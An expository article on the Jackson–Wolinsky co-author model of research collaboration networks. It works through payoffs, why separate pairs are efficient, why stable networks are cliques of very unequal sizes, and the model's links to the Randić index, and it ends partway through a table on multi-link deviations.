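# The Jackson–Wolinsky co-author model: which collaboration networks form, and which would be best

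## The model: researchers who divide their time among joint projects

The Jackson–Wolinsky co-author model is a simple mathematical model of scientific collaboration. Researchers gain from working together, but each has a fixed amount of time to divide among their joint projects. Each pair decides for itself whether to collaborate. The model belongs to the theory of network formation, a branch of game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose). Economists use it as a standard example of how sensible individual choices can produce a poor result for the group. Total output is highest when researchers work in separate pairs, but the networks that nobody has reason to change are much denser.

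The model's inventors, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky, were colleagues at Northwestern University. In his *Acceptance speech* for a science prize, Jackson (2022) traced the work to a lunch conversation with Wolinsky about how to model "power". The conversation took place in the early 1990s, according to Price (2021) in *Matthew Jackson*, an interview for a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Sociologists had already studied networks extensively, but according to Jackson (2003) in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, their work mostly lacked an account of how people with their own interests come to form a network, and of whether the result is good for them as a group.

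Jackson and Wolinsky (1994), in the Northwestern discussion paper *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, asked which networks will last when self-interested people can start and end relationships as they please, and whether those networks have the highest total value. They concluded that the lasting networks and the most valuable ones need not overlap at all. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the paper under the same title two years later, and people cite that version, Jackson and Wolinsky (1996). The co-author model is the later of its two worked examples and takes up less than three of its thirty-one pages.

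### Agents, links and degrees

Each agent in the model is a researcher, and N is the number of agents. A link between two agents is a joint project. Both must agree to start it, and either can end it alone. A network is the list of links that exist at a given moment. The degree of agent i, written n_i, is the number of links i has.

A component is a set of agents who are linked to one another, directly or through others, and to nobody outside the set. A component is a clique if every two agents in it have a link. In the complete network, every two of the N agents have a link.

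In this model, two researchers are either linked by a joint project or not linked at all. Jackson and Wolinsky knew that this was a simplification and left links of varying strength outside the scope of their paper.

### What an agent gets

The payoff of agent i, written u_i, is what i gets from the whole network. Jackson and Wolinsky first wrote it in a very general way:

u_i = Σ w_i(n_i, j, n_j) − c(n_i)

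The sum runs over i's partners. The quantity w_i(n_i, j, n_j) is the benefit i gets from working with j when i has n_i projects and j has n_j, and c(n_i) is the cost to i of maintaining n_i links. The benefit depends on j as well as n_j because a project with a gifted colleague can be worth more than one with an equally busy but less gifted colleague.

They did not analyse this general version. Their results concern a special form, which Jackson (2001), in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, and other economists after him, have used as "the" co-author model:

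u_i = Σ ( 1/n_i + 1/n_j + 1/(n_i n_j) ) if i has at least one link, and u_i = 0 if i has none.

The formula assumes that each agent has one unit of time and splits it equally among their projects, so someone with four projects gives a quarter to each. The term 1/n_i is therefore the time that i puts into the project with j, and 1/n_j is the time that j puts in. The remaining term, 1/(n_i n_j), is the product of these two shares. It represents synergy, the extra output from working together, and is large only when both agents give the project a lot of time. Two agents who work on nothing else get 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 from their project. If each has two projects, a project between them yields 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.25. If each has ten, it yields 0.21, with only 0.01 of that from synergy.

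This form assumes that all agents are equally able, so partners differ only in how busy they are. Agents cannot favour one project over another; they choose only whom to work with. Both partners get the full value of their project, much as two authors can each list the same paper on a CV. Because the expression is symmetric in i and j, the two always get equal amounts from the project.

The formula becomes easier to read after a little rearrangement. Agent i has n_i projects and puts 1/n_i into each, so the own-time terms always add up to 1. The rest can be grouped:

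u_i = 1 + (1 + 1/n_i) × Σ 1/n_j

The leading 1 is i's own time, which is worth the same in total however i divides it. The sum Σ 1/n_j is all the time that i's partners give to their projects with i. The factor 1 + 1/n_i counts that time once and then adds the synergy. An agent therefore does well by having partners who give them a lot of time. Dividing their own time among more projects lowers their payoff only through the factor, which is 2 for an agent with a single project and falls towards 1 as the number of projects grows.

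The special form has no link fee c(n_i), and adding one makes a different model. The drawback of a link is dilution, the loss on an agent's existing projects when a new project takes a share of that agent's time. When i takes on another project, i loses only some of the synergy on the old ones, because the time withdrawn from them goes to work in the new one. The old partners lose that synergy and i's time, and get nothing in exchange.

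An agent with no links gets 0 in the 1996 paper but 1 in Jackson's 2003 survey. Jackson had explained in a 2001 footnote that a person without co-authors can still do research. The choice doesn't affect which networks are stable. An agent with a single partner j gets 1 + 2/n_j, which is more than either value, so nobody prefers to work alone.

Economists still build on the model. Fixary, Castera and Laraki (2026), in *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games*, treat it as a classical application of the theory and list features of modern science that it lacks: papers by more than two people, collaborations of differing intensity, and limits on funding and supervision as well as time. One of their extensions keeps the model's basic form, in which each person contributes less to a project as their total workload grows and a synergy term multiplies the contributions together.

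### Three agents, worked by hand

Three agents, A, B and C, are enough to see how the model behaves. They can form eight networks with four shapes: no links, one link, two links and three links.

With no links, everybody gets 0. If only A and B work together, they get 3 each and C gets 0.

Now let B also work with C, so the network is the path A–B–C. B gives half a unit of time to each project, and A and C each give a whole unit to theirs. Each project is worth 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 = 2 to each of its co-authors, so A and C each get 2, while B gets 4 from two projects.

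If A and C also work together, the network becomes a triangle. Everyone then has two projects, each worth 1.25, and gets 2.5 in total.

| Network | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair A–B, with C alone | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Path A–B–C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Triangle | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Suppose that A and B work only with each other, and that C, who has no projects, proposes one to B. If B accepts, B's project with A drops in value from 3 to 2, but the new project brings in 2, so B gains 1 overall. C goes from 0 to 2, so both want the link. A goes from 3 to 2 but cannot block the new project, because it needs only the consent of B and C. A could retaliate by ending the project with B, but would then have nothing.

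An externality is an effect of a link on agents who are not part of it, such as the loss of 1 that B and C impose on A. B and C gain 3 between them, which is more than A loses, so the link is good for the group.

Suppose B works with both A and C, and A and C then start a project together. For each of them, the project with B falls in value from 2 to 1.25, but the new project is also worth 1.25, so each goes from 2 to 2.5. B now gets only half of A's time and half of C's, and falls from 4 to 2.5. A and C together gain 1 and B loses 1.5, so the total falls from 8 to 7.5. A and C still have reason to form the link, because the decision is theirs and each of them gains.

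### Which networks last, and which are best

Jackson and Wolinsky's test for whether a network will last is pairwise stability. A network is pairwise stable if it meets both of these conditions:

- No agent would get a higher payoff by cutting one of their links.
- For any two agents without a link, if adding the link would raise the payoff of one of them, it would lower the payoff of the other.

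Only the triangle in the table passes the test. If no one is linked, any two agents gain by working together. In the pair, the third agent and either of the linked agents both gain by forming a link, which creates the path. In the path, the two end agents both gain by linking to each other, which creates the triangle. The triangle has no links left to add, and an agent who cut one would become the end of a path and get 2 instead of 2.5.

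Under the second condition, a link forms if one agent would gain from it and the other would neither gain nor lose. *The Expected Number of Pairwise Stable Networks* (Herings, Predtetchinski and Seel, 2026) uses a more lenient definition, in which a missing link makes a network unstable only if adding it would make both agents strictly better off. The paper draws payoffs at random, so exact ties practically never occur and the choice of rule doesn't matter. In the co-author model payoffs are simple fractions, and ties do occur. Take five agents, two in a pair and three in a triangle. A member of the pair gets 3. If that agent also links to a member of the triangle, they will have one partner of degree 1 and one of degree 3, and will get 1 + (3/2) × (1 + 1/3), which is again 3. The member of the triangle goes from 2.5 to 3. The original network is therefore unstable under Jackson and Wolinsky's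 rule but stable under the lenient one, so Jackson and Wolinsky's results should be read using their own rule.

The Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, is a poor test of which networks will form because a link takes two people. In a game that the game theorist Roger Myerson described in 1991, everyone names the people they want to be linked to, and a link forms when two people name each other. As Gilles (2019) explains in *Building social networks under consent*, the network with no links is always an equilibrium of that game. If nobody names you, you gain nothing by naming them. In the co-author model, three researchers working alone and getting 0 each would therefore count as a settled outcome, although any two of them could get 3 each by agreeing to collaborate. Pairwise stability rules this out by letting two people act together.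 Herings and colleagues call it the most influential solution concept in the economics of network formation.

This is still a weak test, as Jackson and Wolinsky stressed. It considers one link at a time, changed by one or two people, and does not describe how a network forms. They chose a weak test because a network that fails it would fail any stricter one, and because it often rules out many networks already. Suppose instead that two agents could drop several links at once. In the triangle, A and B could both stop working with C and keep only their joint project, which would raise each of them from 2.5 to 3. The pair would then give way to the path, the path to the triangle, and the cycle would repeat. Jackson and Wolinsky noted that under this stricter test the co-author model has no stable network. (With only two agents, the pair is stable because there is nobody to drop.) In what follows,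 "stable" therefore means safe from small changes, made one at a time.

Jackson and Wolinsky called a network "strongly efficient", or efficient for short, if it has the highest possible sum of payoffs. Among three researchers, the efficient network is the path, with a sum of 8. The only pairwise stable network is the triangle, with a sum of 7.5. It is over-connected, meaning that it has more links than the efficient network. Pairing off three researchers would leave one idle, and the sum is higher if that researcher is attached to the pair.

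Adding up payoffs is a stronger standard than Pareto efficiency, which economists often prefer and which a network meets as long as no other network would be better for everyone. The pair, the path and the triangle are all Pareto efficient, since moving from any of them to another makes somebody worse off. Adding up payoffs ranks them, but it treats a gain to one researcher as making up for an equal loss to another. That is easiest to justify if researchers can compensate each other. With payments between them, the path could give everybody 8/3, about 2.67, which beats the triangle's 2.5 for all three. Without payments, B keeps the full 4, and A and C have reason to prefer the triangle.

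### The connections model

The other example in Jackson and Wolinsky's paper, the connections model, is about friendship and the exchange of information, and it works almost the opposite way. Links there have an explicit cost, and people benefit from indirect contacts. In its simplest version a direct contact is worth δ, a number between 0 and 1, a friend of a friend is worth δ², a contact three steps away is worth δ³, and each link costs c to each of the two people in it. On the path A–B–C, A and C get δ + δ² − c each and B gets 2δ − 2c. A link between two other people can only help you, because it may bring you closer to somebody, whereas in the co-author model it can only hurt you, by taking up a partner's time. The efficient network is the complete network if c is low, a star with everybody linked to one central person if c is somewhat higher, and the empty network if c is very high.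 Private choices can lead to an inefficient network here too, but it may have too few links as well as too many. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the path is the best network for three people, with a sum of 0.1. But B gets −0.2 from it, because B bears the cost of two links and only A and C benefit from the indirect contact. B would do better to cut a link, and the only pairwise stable network is the empty one.

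## The efficient network: separate pairs

Among three researchers, the path gives the highest total payoff, 8. For larger groups, a short formula for the total payoff makes it unnecessary to compare networks one by one. By this formula, the total is highest in separate pairs if the number of researchers is even, and in pairs plus one path of three if it is odd.

### Adding up the payoffs

Both co-authors get the full value of a project, so agent i's unit of time counts twice in the total value, once for i and once for i's partners. Each of these contributions adds up to 1, however many projects i has. Every agent with a link therefore adds exactly 2 to the total through time alone, and only the synergy depends on who works with whom.

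The synergy that i receives is the sum of 1/(n_i n_j) over i's n_i partners. That is the same as the average of 1/n_j over those partners. Write a_i for this average. If everyone has a link, then

total payoff = 2N + (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_N)

and if only L of the agents have a link, the first term is 2L and the sum runs over those L agents. On the path A–B–C, A and C each have an average of 1/2, because their only partner has two projects. B has an average of 1, because both of B's partners have one project. The total is 6 + 2 = 8, as before.

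Jackson and Wolinsky complete the proof for even N by bounding the averages. Since 1/n_j is never more than 1, no average is more than 1, and the total is at most 3N. The total reaches 3N only if everyone has a link and every agent's partners all have degree 1. Since everyone with a link is somebody's partner, everyone must have degree 1, so the network consists of N/2 separate pairs.

### An odd number of agents

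Jackson and Wolinsky's proposition does not cover odd N, where the agents cannot all pair off. Some agent then has no link, or some component has at least three agents. An agent without a link falls 3 short of the ceiling of 3 per agent, or 2 short if working alone is worth 1. The total payoff of a component of three or more agents is at least 1 below its ceiling.

To prove this, we count the agents in the component who have only one link. The partner of such an agent must have at least two links, since otherwise the two would form a component of their own. The agent's average is therefore at most 1/2, so it falls short of 1 by at least 1/2.

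- If there are two or more such agents, the shortfalls already add up to at least 1.
- If there is exactly one, the component has at least four agents, because a path of three has two agents with one link and a triangle has none. Apart from the one-link agent and that agent's partner, at least two agents remain, and all of their partners have two or more links. Their averages are at most 1/2 too, so the component falls at least 1.5 short.
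- If there is none, every average is at most 1/2. With three or more agents, the component again falls at least 1.5 short.

A shortfall of exactly 1 therefore requires two agents with one link each, whose partners have two links, and an average of 1 for everybody else. An agent has an average of 1 only if all its partners have one link, so the two agents must be the ends of a path of three. The best network for odd N (three or more) is therefore a set of pairs plus one path of three, with a total of 3N − 1.

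With an odd number of researchers, the group's best total is 1 unit below the upper bound of 3 per researcher, however large the group is. Five researchers reach 14 out of 15, and 101 reach 302 out of 303.

### The worst network

The same formula shows that the complete network has the lowest total of any network in which everyone has a link. Nobody can have more than N − 1 partners, so every average is at least 1/(N − 1) and the total is at least 2N + N/(N − 1). Only the complete network has a total that low. In the complete network, each agent gets 2 + 1/(N − 1), which falls towards 2 as the group grows. This network is often stable, as the next section explains.

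With four agents, each gets a utility of 7/3 (about 2.33) in the complete network and 3 in two separate pairs. Jackson made this comparison in his 2001 paper but gave 2.5 for the complete network, which is the correct figure for a triangle of three agents. His conclusion that all four would be better off in pairs still holds.

The formula also limits the harm from dilution. If everyone has at least one project, the total lies between 2N and 3N, so even the worst such network yields more than two-thirds of the best. Leaving people out can do much more damage. If ten agents form only a single pair, the total is 6, compared with a maximum of 30.

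It's tempting to conclude that fewer links always mean a higher total. The totals for ten agents show otherwise:

| Network of ten agents | Links | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate pairs | 5 | 30 |
| One path through everybody | 9 | 25.5 |
| One ring | 10 | 25 |
| Star, with nine agents linked to a central one | 9 | 22 |
| Two groups of five, with every agent linked to all of the other group | 25 | 22 |
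| Complete network | 45 | 21.11 |

The path and the star have the same number of links, but the path's total output is 3.5 higher. In the star, nine people give all their time to one person, who can give each of them only a ninth of a unit of time in return. The star does no better than the fifth network, which has almost three times as many links.

### The Randić index

Graph theorists had their own reasons to study the part of the total that varies. In 1975 the chemist Milan Randić proposed a number to measure how branched the carbon skeleton of a hydrocarbon is, treating atoms as nodes and bonds as links. The number correlates well with boiling points and other properties, as Li, Shi and Wang (2008) recount in *An Updated Survey on the Randić Index*. In 1998 the mathematicians Béla Bollobás and Paul Erdős generalised it. For any exponent α, the general Randić index adds up (n_i n_j)^α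 over all links. With α = −1 each link contributes 1/(n_i n_j), which is exactly the synergy of a project in the co-author model. Both co-authors receive that synergy, so if everyone has a link,

total payoff = 2N + 2R,

where R is the index with exponent −1.

Known results about R therefore apply here. Li and Yang proved in 2004 that if everyone has a link, R is at least N/(2(N − 1)) and at most N/2 rounded down. *On the normalized Laplacian energy and general Randić index R−1 of graphs* (Cavers, Fallat and Kirkland, 2010) states the theorem and identifies the networks that reach each bound. The complete network has the lowest R, and separate pairs have the highest, with one path of three people if N is odd. This confirms all three results above.

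For the networks in between, Cavers and colleagues quote bounds that depend only on the smallest and largest number of links anyone has. If everyone has at least d links, the total payoff is at most N(2 + 1/d), and if nobody has more than D links, it is at least N(2 + 1/D). The average payoff is therefore 2.5 when everyone has exactly two projects and 2.33 when everyone has three. Going from one project each to two lowers the average by 0.5, and all further projects together lower it by less than another 0.5.

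*Bounds and power means for the general Randic index* (2015) gives a lower bound on a network's total synergy. If the largest set of agents who are all linked to one another has ω members, the total is at least ω/(ω − 1). A network without triangles has ω = 2, so its total synergy is at least 2. The star and the two groups of five both have a total synergy of exactly 2.

Separate pairs also leave no route by which an idea could pass from one pair to another. The model's payoffs don't count such routes, but connecting everyone would lower the total. Cavers and colleagues proved that if N is at least 3 and the whole network is one component, R is at most 15(N + 1)/56. In a large group, this limits the total to about 2.54 per head, at least 0.46 less than with separate pairs. Some networks come very close to the limit. In one of them, a hub is linked to many agents, each of these has three further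 partners, and each of those partners has one more partner who has no other links.

Cutting a link between two agents who both have other projects can raise or lower the total. Cavers and colleagues showed that the gain is at most 1.5 and the loss is less than 0.5. Cutting the middle link in a path of four agents raises the total from 10.5 to 12, the largest possible gain. In a ten-agent star where two of the outer agents also work with each other, ending their joint project lowers the total from 22.28 to 22, because the two were better partners for each other than the overstretched agent in the centre.

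Li and Yang prove that removing the link with the least synergy in the network raises the total if both of its agents have other projects. The time it frees goes to projects with at least as much synergy, and the gain on those projects is at least twice the loss. Somebody with authority over the whole network could therefore start from the complete network and raise the total one cut at a time. But this procedure may end in a star instead of separate pairs, because cutting any link in a star would leave somebody without a project. Mathematicians have since worked out extremes of the general index for many families of networks, and Swartz and Vetrík (2022) collect these results in *Survey on the general Randić index*.

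### What the result depends on

Without the synergy term, every network in which everyone has a link would have the same total, 2N, so pairs would have no advantage. If synergy counted s times as much as it does in the model, pairs would still be best for any positive s, and the complete network would fall short of the best total by less than s/(2 + s) of it. That limit is a third when s is 1, and under 5% when s is 0.1. If co-authors got in each other's way, so that s was negative, the complete network would beat the pairs.

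The form of the synergy term matters even more. The model multiplies the two time shares, so if both people double their time on a project, its synergy quadruples. Suppose instead that synergy is (1/(n_i n_j))^β. The survey by Li and colleagues lists the maximum of the general Randić index for every exponent, and for even N the best network changes at β = 1/2:

- Above 1/2, separate pairs are best.
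- At exactly 1/2, where the quantity is Randić's main index of 1975, pairs tie with the complete network and with every other network in which all agents have the same degree.
- Below 1/2, the complete network is best. With β = 1/4 and ten agents it produces 50, against 30 for the pairs.

The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so total synergy is at most the sum of n_i^(1 − 2β) over all agents. This bound is largest when everyone has one link if β is above 1/2, and when everyone has N − 1 links if β is below 1/2. The case for pairs therefore requires synergy to grow more than in proportion to the time both people put in. That is plausible for work that needs long concentration, but less so when a colleague mainly gives occasional advice.

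Letting agents divide their time unequally would not raise the maximum total payoff, but it would allow dense networks to reach it. For any one agent, holding everyone else's division fixed, total synergy is a weighted sum of that agent's time shares, so giving all their time to the partner who gives them the most time never lowers it. After every agent has done this in turn, each works with only one partner, and synergy comes only from pairs who have chosen each other. There are at most N/2 such pairs, rounded down, and each adds 2, so the maximum is still 3N for even N and 3N − 1 for odd N. Ten agents could all be linked to one another, spend all their time in five pairs, and still produce 30. Under the equal split, a dense network does worse because every extra link takes time from existing partners.

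Fixary and colleagues let agents choose how much of a limited budget goes to each collaboration, but each collaboration has a single weight, which counts in full against every member's budget. With co-author payoffs, this rule would change which network is best for three agents. On the path, B could no longer give A half a unit while A gives B a whole unit, so A and C would have time left over. The best arrangement would be the triangle with half a unit on each link, which yields a total payoff of 7.5.

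The model also assumes that a second partner brings nothing that the first could not. *A Model of Collaboration Network Formation with Heterogeneous Skills* (Anderson, 2011) instead gives each agent a set of skills and a problem to solve, and a team can solve the problem only if its members together have all the required skills. A solved problem is worth 1, which the team shares equally. The total payoff is therefore the number of problems solved, and any network in which every problem is solved is efficient. If three agents face the same problem and each has a different one of the three skills it needs, no pair can solve it, but the trio can solve all three copies. Anderson's model does not limit agents' time, so helping a colleague takes nothing away from an agent's other projects.

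## The stable networks: cliques of very unequal size

Separate pairs have the highest total payoff, but they are not stable. If an agent in one pair and an agent in another start a project together, each agent's payoff rises from 3 to 3.25, so both agree to it. Jackson and Wolinsky showed that every pairwise stable network consists of one or more separate cliques, all of very different sizes. If one clique has 3 members, for example, the next larger one must have at least 9. The complete network, a single clique of everybody, is always stable.

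### When an agent wants one more project

The previous section used a_i for the average of 1/n_k over i's partners k. Partner k gives each project 1/n_k of their time, so a_i is the average amount of time that i's partners give to i. It is also the total synergy i receives, which means that i's payoff has three parts:

u_i = 1 + (time that i's partners give to i) + a_i

Suppose that i considers a link with j. Agent j already has n_j projects and would divide their time among n_j + 1, so the new project would get t = 1/(n_j + 1) of j's time. The time that i receives rises by t. The average a_i falls by (a_i − t)/(n_i + 1), because j now counts in it alongside the n_i old partners. Agent i gains if the rise is larger than the fall:

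t > (a_i − t)/(n_i + 1)

Multiplying by n_i + 1, collecting the terms in t and putting back t = 1/(n_j + 1) gives the condition in Jackson and Wolinsky's proof:

(n_i + 2)/(n_j + 1) > a_i

Agent i wants any partner who would give more than a_i/(n_i + 2) of a unit of time. An agent with one partner will accept a second who would give more than a third as much time as the first does. An agent with eight partners will accept a ninth partner who would give more than a tenth of the average time the present eight give. Agents with many partners are less choosy because one newcomer hardly changes their average.

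Suppose an agent has three partners, with 1, 2 and 6 projects. They give the agent 1, 1/2 and 1/6 of a unit of time, an average of 5/9. The condition is then 5/(n_j + 1) > 5/9, so the agent wants to work with anyone who has up to 7 projects, is indifferent to someone with 8, and refuses anyone with more. An agent without partners has no synergy to lose and wants to work with everyone.

By the same calculation in reverse, if i has n_i projects, including one with j, then i is willing to keep j as long as (n_i + 1)/n_j is at least the average of 1/n_k over i's other partners.

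### Why stable networks split into cliques

An agent always wants to link with someone who is no busier than they are. If n_j is at most n_i, the left side of the condition is greater than 1, while a_i is an average of fractions no greater than 1. Two unlinked agents with the same degree therefore both want a link, so in a stable network all agents with the same degree work with one another.

This rules out most networks. Of the six ten-agent networks compared in the previous section, the pairs, the path, the ring, the star and the two groups of five all contain unlinked agents with equal degrees. Only the complete network satisfies the condition. A stable network also has no isolated agents, since an agent without links wants to link with everybody, and everybody would accept because that agent has no more links than they do.

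In a stable network, each agent i wants to work with anyone who has no more links than i's busiest current partner. To prove this, let j be that partner, and let h be someone who has no more links than j and does not yet work with i. The argument depends on how many links i has.

- If i has at least n_j − 1 links, the left side of the condition, (n_i + 2)/(n_h + 1), is at least 1. The average a_i is below 1 unless every partner of i has only one project. In that case h has at most one project too, and the left side is at least 3/2. Either way, i wants h.
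- If i has fewer than n_j − 1 links, the proof uses the fact that i is willing to keep j. This means that (n_i + 1)/n_j is at least the average over i's other partners, which is itself at least a_i because j gives i the least time. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 makes it larger, so (n_i + 2)/(n_j + 1) is greater than a_i. Since h is no busier than j, (n_i + 2)/(n_h + 1) is greater than a_i as well. (If j is i's only partner, a_i is 1/n_j, and 3/(n_h + 1) is clearly more than that.)

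The idea behind the second case is that i already accepts a partner as busy as j. Another equally busy partner takes less away from i's existing collaborations than j did, because i now has more partners to average over.

Now let j be an agent with the most links in the network, and suppose that one of j's partners, i, has fewer. Because j has more partners than i, j has another partner, h, who does not work with i. Both i and h work with j, and nobody is busier than j, so i and h want to work with each other. They would form a link, so the network was not stable.

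In a stable network, then, everyone who works with a busiest agent is equally busy. The busiest agents therefore work with nobody else, and they all work with one another because their degrees are equal, so they form a clique. The same argument applies to the remaining agents, whose busiest members form a second clique, and so on until nobody is left. No two cliques can have the same size, because their members would have equal degrees and would want to link.

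Jackson and Wolinsky gave the part about h only one sentence, as did Jackson (2008) in the textbook *Social and Economic Networks*. The result is a strong prediction, since any two co-authors of the same researcher must also work with each other, and nobody can belong to two groups.

### Why nobody leaves a clique

In a clique of m agents, each agent has m − 1 partners, who each give that agent 1/(m − 1) of their time. Each agent's payoff is therefore 2 + 1/(m − 1), as in a complete network of m agents.

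Suppose that one agent in a clique of three or more cuts one link. The agent gives the remaining projects more time, and because each remaining partner still gives the agent 1/(m − 1) of a unit of time, the extra synergy exactly replaces the synergy of the lost project. The agent loses only the 1/(m − 1) of a unit of time that the former partner gave, so the payoff falls from 2 + 1/(m − 1) to 2, whatever the size of the clique. In a clique of two, cutting the link leaves the agent with no project, which is even worse.

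The complete network is stable for every N because it has no missing links to add, and cutting any link hurts the agent who cuts it. That loss shrinks as the group grows, from 0.5 in a triangle to 0.11 among ten agents and 0.01 among 101.

### How far apart the sizes must be

Suppose a network has two cliques, one with m members and a smaller one with n. A member of the larger clique always wants a link with a member of the smaller one, because that person is less busy. The cliques stay apart only if the members of the smaller one refuse such links.

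A member of the smaller clique has n − 1 partners who each give 1/(n − 1) of their time. By the linking condition, this agent wants a newcomer who would give more than 1/(n − 1) divided by n + 1, which is 1/(n² − 1). A member of the larger clique has m − 1 projects and would give 1/m of their time to a new one. There are three possibilities:

- If m is less than n² − 1, both agents gain and the link forms.
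- If m is exactly n² − 1, the member of the smaller clique neither gains nor loses. The other agent gains, so under Jackson and Wolinsky's rule for ties the link forms.
- If m is n² or more, the member of the smaller clique would lose and refuses.

A set of cliques is therefore stable exactly when each clique is at least as large as the square of the next largest clique's size.

The smallest example has six agents, four in one clique and two in the other. Each member of the pair has a payoff of 3. If one of them starts a project with a member of the clique of four, they gain a quarter of that agent's time and 1/8 in synergy, but their synergy with their old partner falls from 1 to 1/2. Their payoff would fall from 3 to 2.875, so they refuse the project. The member of the clique of four would have gained from it, with a payoff rising from 2.33 to 2.875.

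If the larger clique had one agent fewer, the new partner would give a third of their time instead of a quarter. The gain would then be 1/3 + 1/6, which equals the loss of 1/2. This is the tie between a triangle and a pair from the first section, and there the link forms. The same thing happens when the smaller clique is a triangle. A member who links to a clique of eight stays at 2.5, but one who links to a clique of nine falls to 2.48.

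Jackson and Wolinsky printed a slightly different rule, m > n². Under that rule the network of four and two would be unstable, although the arithmetic above shows that nobody wants to change it. The error is in the last lines of their proof. They found that a member of the smaller clique is not strictly willing to link exactly when m ≥ n² − 1. From this they correctly deduced that a member of the larger clique has more links than the square of the number a member of the smaller clique has. In the proposition, however, they stated this bound for the number of members instead of links, which does not follow. Jackson repeated the strict version in the textbook, as did Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç (2008) in *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation*.

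The proof's inequality, m ≥ n² − 1, is exactly right under the more lenient rule for ties, by which a link forms only if both agents strictly gain. The rest of the proof works under either rule, because every link in it makes both agents strictly better off. The choice matters more than it may seem, because a small difference between two cliques grows with each further clique:

| Rule | Smallest network with two cliques | Smallest with a triangle beside a larger clique | Smallest with three cliques |
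|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rule for ties: m ≥ n² − 1 | 3 + 2 (5 agents) | 8 + 3 (11 agents) | 8 + 3 + 2 (13 agents) |
| Jackson and Wolinsky's rule for ties: m ≥ n² | 4 + 2 (6 agents) | 9 + 3 (12 agents) | 16 + 4 + 2 (22 agents) |
| As printed: m > n² | 5 + 2 (7 agents) | 10 + 3 (13 agents) | 26 + 5 + 2 (33 agents) |

The square in the rule depends on how much synergy counts. Suppose, as in the previous section, that it counts s times as much as in the model. If s is at most 1, the argument for cliques still holds, and a member of a clique of n refuses a member of a clique of m if m is greater than (n − 1)(n + s)/s. With s = 1 this is n² − 1 again. With s = 0.1, the members of a pair refuse only members of cliques of 22 or more, because they have little synergy to lose.

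Stronger synergy makes agents less willing to add links. Once s reaches 2, twice the value Jackson and Wolinsky assumed, two agents from different pairs have no reason to link, because each would gain 1/2 in time and lose at least 1/2 in synergy. Separate pairs are then both efficient and stable, so the conflict between efficiency and stability in their model depends on synergy being fairly weak.

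### Which networks are on the list

For small groups the list is short. With two to five agents, only the complete network is stable. From six agents on, a pair can exist beside a clique of everybody else. From twelve on, a triangle can too, and from twenty a clique of four. With 22 agents, three cliques are possible for the first time:

- all 22 in one clique
- 20 + 2
- 19 + 3
- 18 + 4
- 16 + 4 + 2

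In the last of these, a member of the pair gets 3, a member of the clique of four gets 2.33 and a member of the clique of sixteen gets 2.07. Everyone in a larger clique would like to work with someone in a smaller one, but members of the smaller cliques do better by working only with each other. A fourth clique needs at least 256 members, the square of 16, so the smallest network with four cliques has 278 agents.

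Stable networks are a tiny fraction of all networks. Six agents can form 32,768 different networks if we distinguish between agents. Only 16 of these are stable, the complete network and the 15 that split the agents into a clique of four and a linked pair. Ten agents can form about 35 trillion networks, of which 46 are stable. Gilles calls this kind of analysis a negative method, because it finds networks that agents have no reason to change by eliminating all the others. It does not show how likely each remaining network is, which depends on the order in which links form. A later section takes this up.

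As N grows, almost everyone must belong to the largest clique. The second largest can have at most √m members, the third at most the square root of that, and so on. The table gives the stable network with the smallest possible largest clique:

| Agents | Cliques | Share in the largest clique |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 + 2 | 67% |
| 12 | 9 + 3 | 75% |
| 22 | 16 + 4 + 2 | 73% |
| 100 | 88 + 9 + 3 | 88% |
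| 1,000 | 962 + 31 + 5 + 2 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 9,889 + 99 + 9 + 3 | 99% |

The share of researchers outside the largest clique is roughly 1/√N at most. Among 10,000 researchers, no more than 111 can be outside it. The rest have at least 9,888 co-authors each, which is unrealistic. The model leaves out many things that keep people from working together, such as distance, differences of subject and the effort of running a project. Its stable networks show how many co-authors researchers would take on if dilution were the only drawback.

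### Changing several links at once

Pairwise stability considers one link at a time, so a stable network might still fall apart if agents could make larger changes. The simplest larger change is for one agent to cut several links at once. In some models, an agent gains by doing this even though cutting any single link would leave it worse off. Gilles and Sarangi (2005), in *Stable Networks and Convex Payoffs*, describe a network of three agents in which one agent is stuck in "bad company". That agent gets 1 with both links, 0 after cutting either of them, and 5 after cutting both.

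This cannot happen in the co-author model. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç proved that an agent in a stable network who cuts several links at once loses exactly the sum of the losses from the separate cuts. As with a single cut, all partners in a clique are equally busy, so the average stays the same however many of them the agent drops, and each dropped partner takes away 1/(m − 1) of a unit of time. An agent who drops k partners and keeps at least one loses k/(m − 1). An agent who drops all of them loses more than 1.

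Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç concluded that every pairwise stable network in the model is also a pairwise-Nash equilibrium, a stricter condition that lets agents cut any number of their links but still add only one at a time. The complete network also meets the even stricter condition of being a "proper" equilibrium in Myerson's game, where everyone names the people they want to work with. A proper equilibrium holds up even if people occasionally make mistakes, as long as the mistakes that hurt them more are rarer. If everybody else names everybody, an agent who leaves anyone out is strictly worse off.

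Their theorem does not extend this to networks with several cliques, because a member of a larger clique would gain by replacing a partner there with someone in a smaller clique. They point out that such exchanges fail because the member of the smaller clique does not consent. This is almost always right for one-for-one exchanges, but there is an exception when m is exactly n². In the network of four and two, suppose a member of the clique of four drops one partner and then offers a project to a member of the pair. The offer now comes with a third of that agent's time instead of a quarter. The pair member's payoff stays at 3, which gives no reason to refuse, while the other agent's payoff rises from 2.33 to 2.56.

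The printed rule, m > n², is thus correct for a different test, in which agents may exchange one partner for another in a single move. Larger exchanges can break up a few more networks. With cliques of five and two, a member of the larger clique who drops two partners can get a member of the pair to agree to a link, which raises the first member's payoff from 2.25 to 2.33. If the larger clique has six or more members, no exchange of this sort can break up the pair.

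Adding several links at once is a more serious problem for small cliques. In the network of four and two, the payoff of a pair member who keeps their old partner and also links to members of the clique of four changes as follows:

| New links | Payoff of the pair member |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.875 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.19 |
| 4 | 3.4 |

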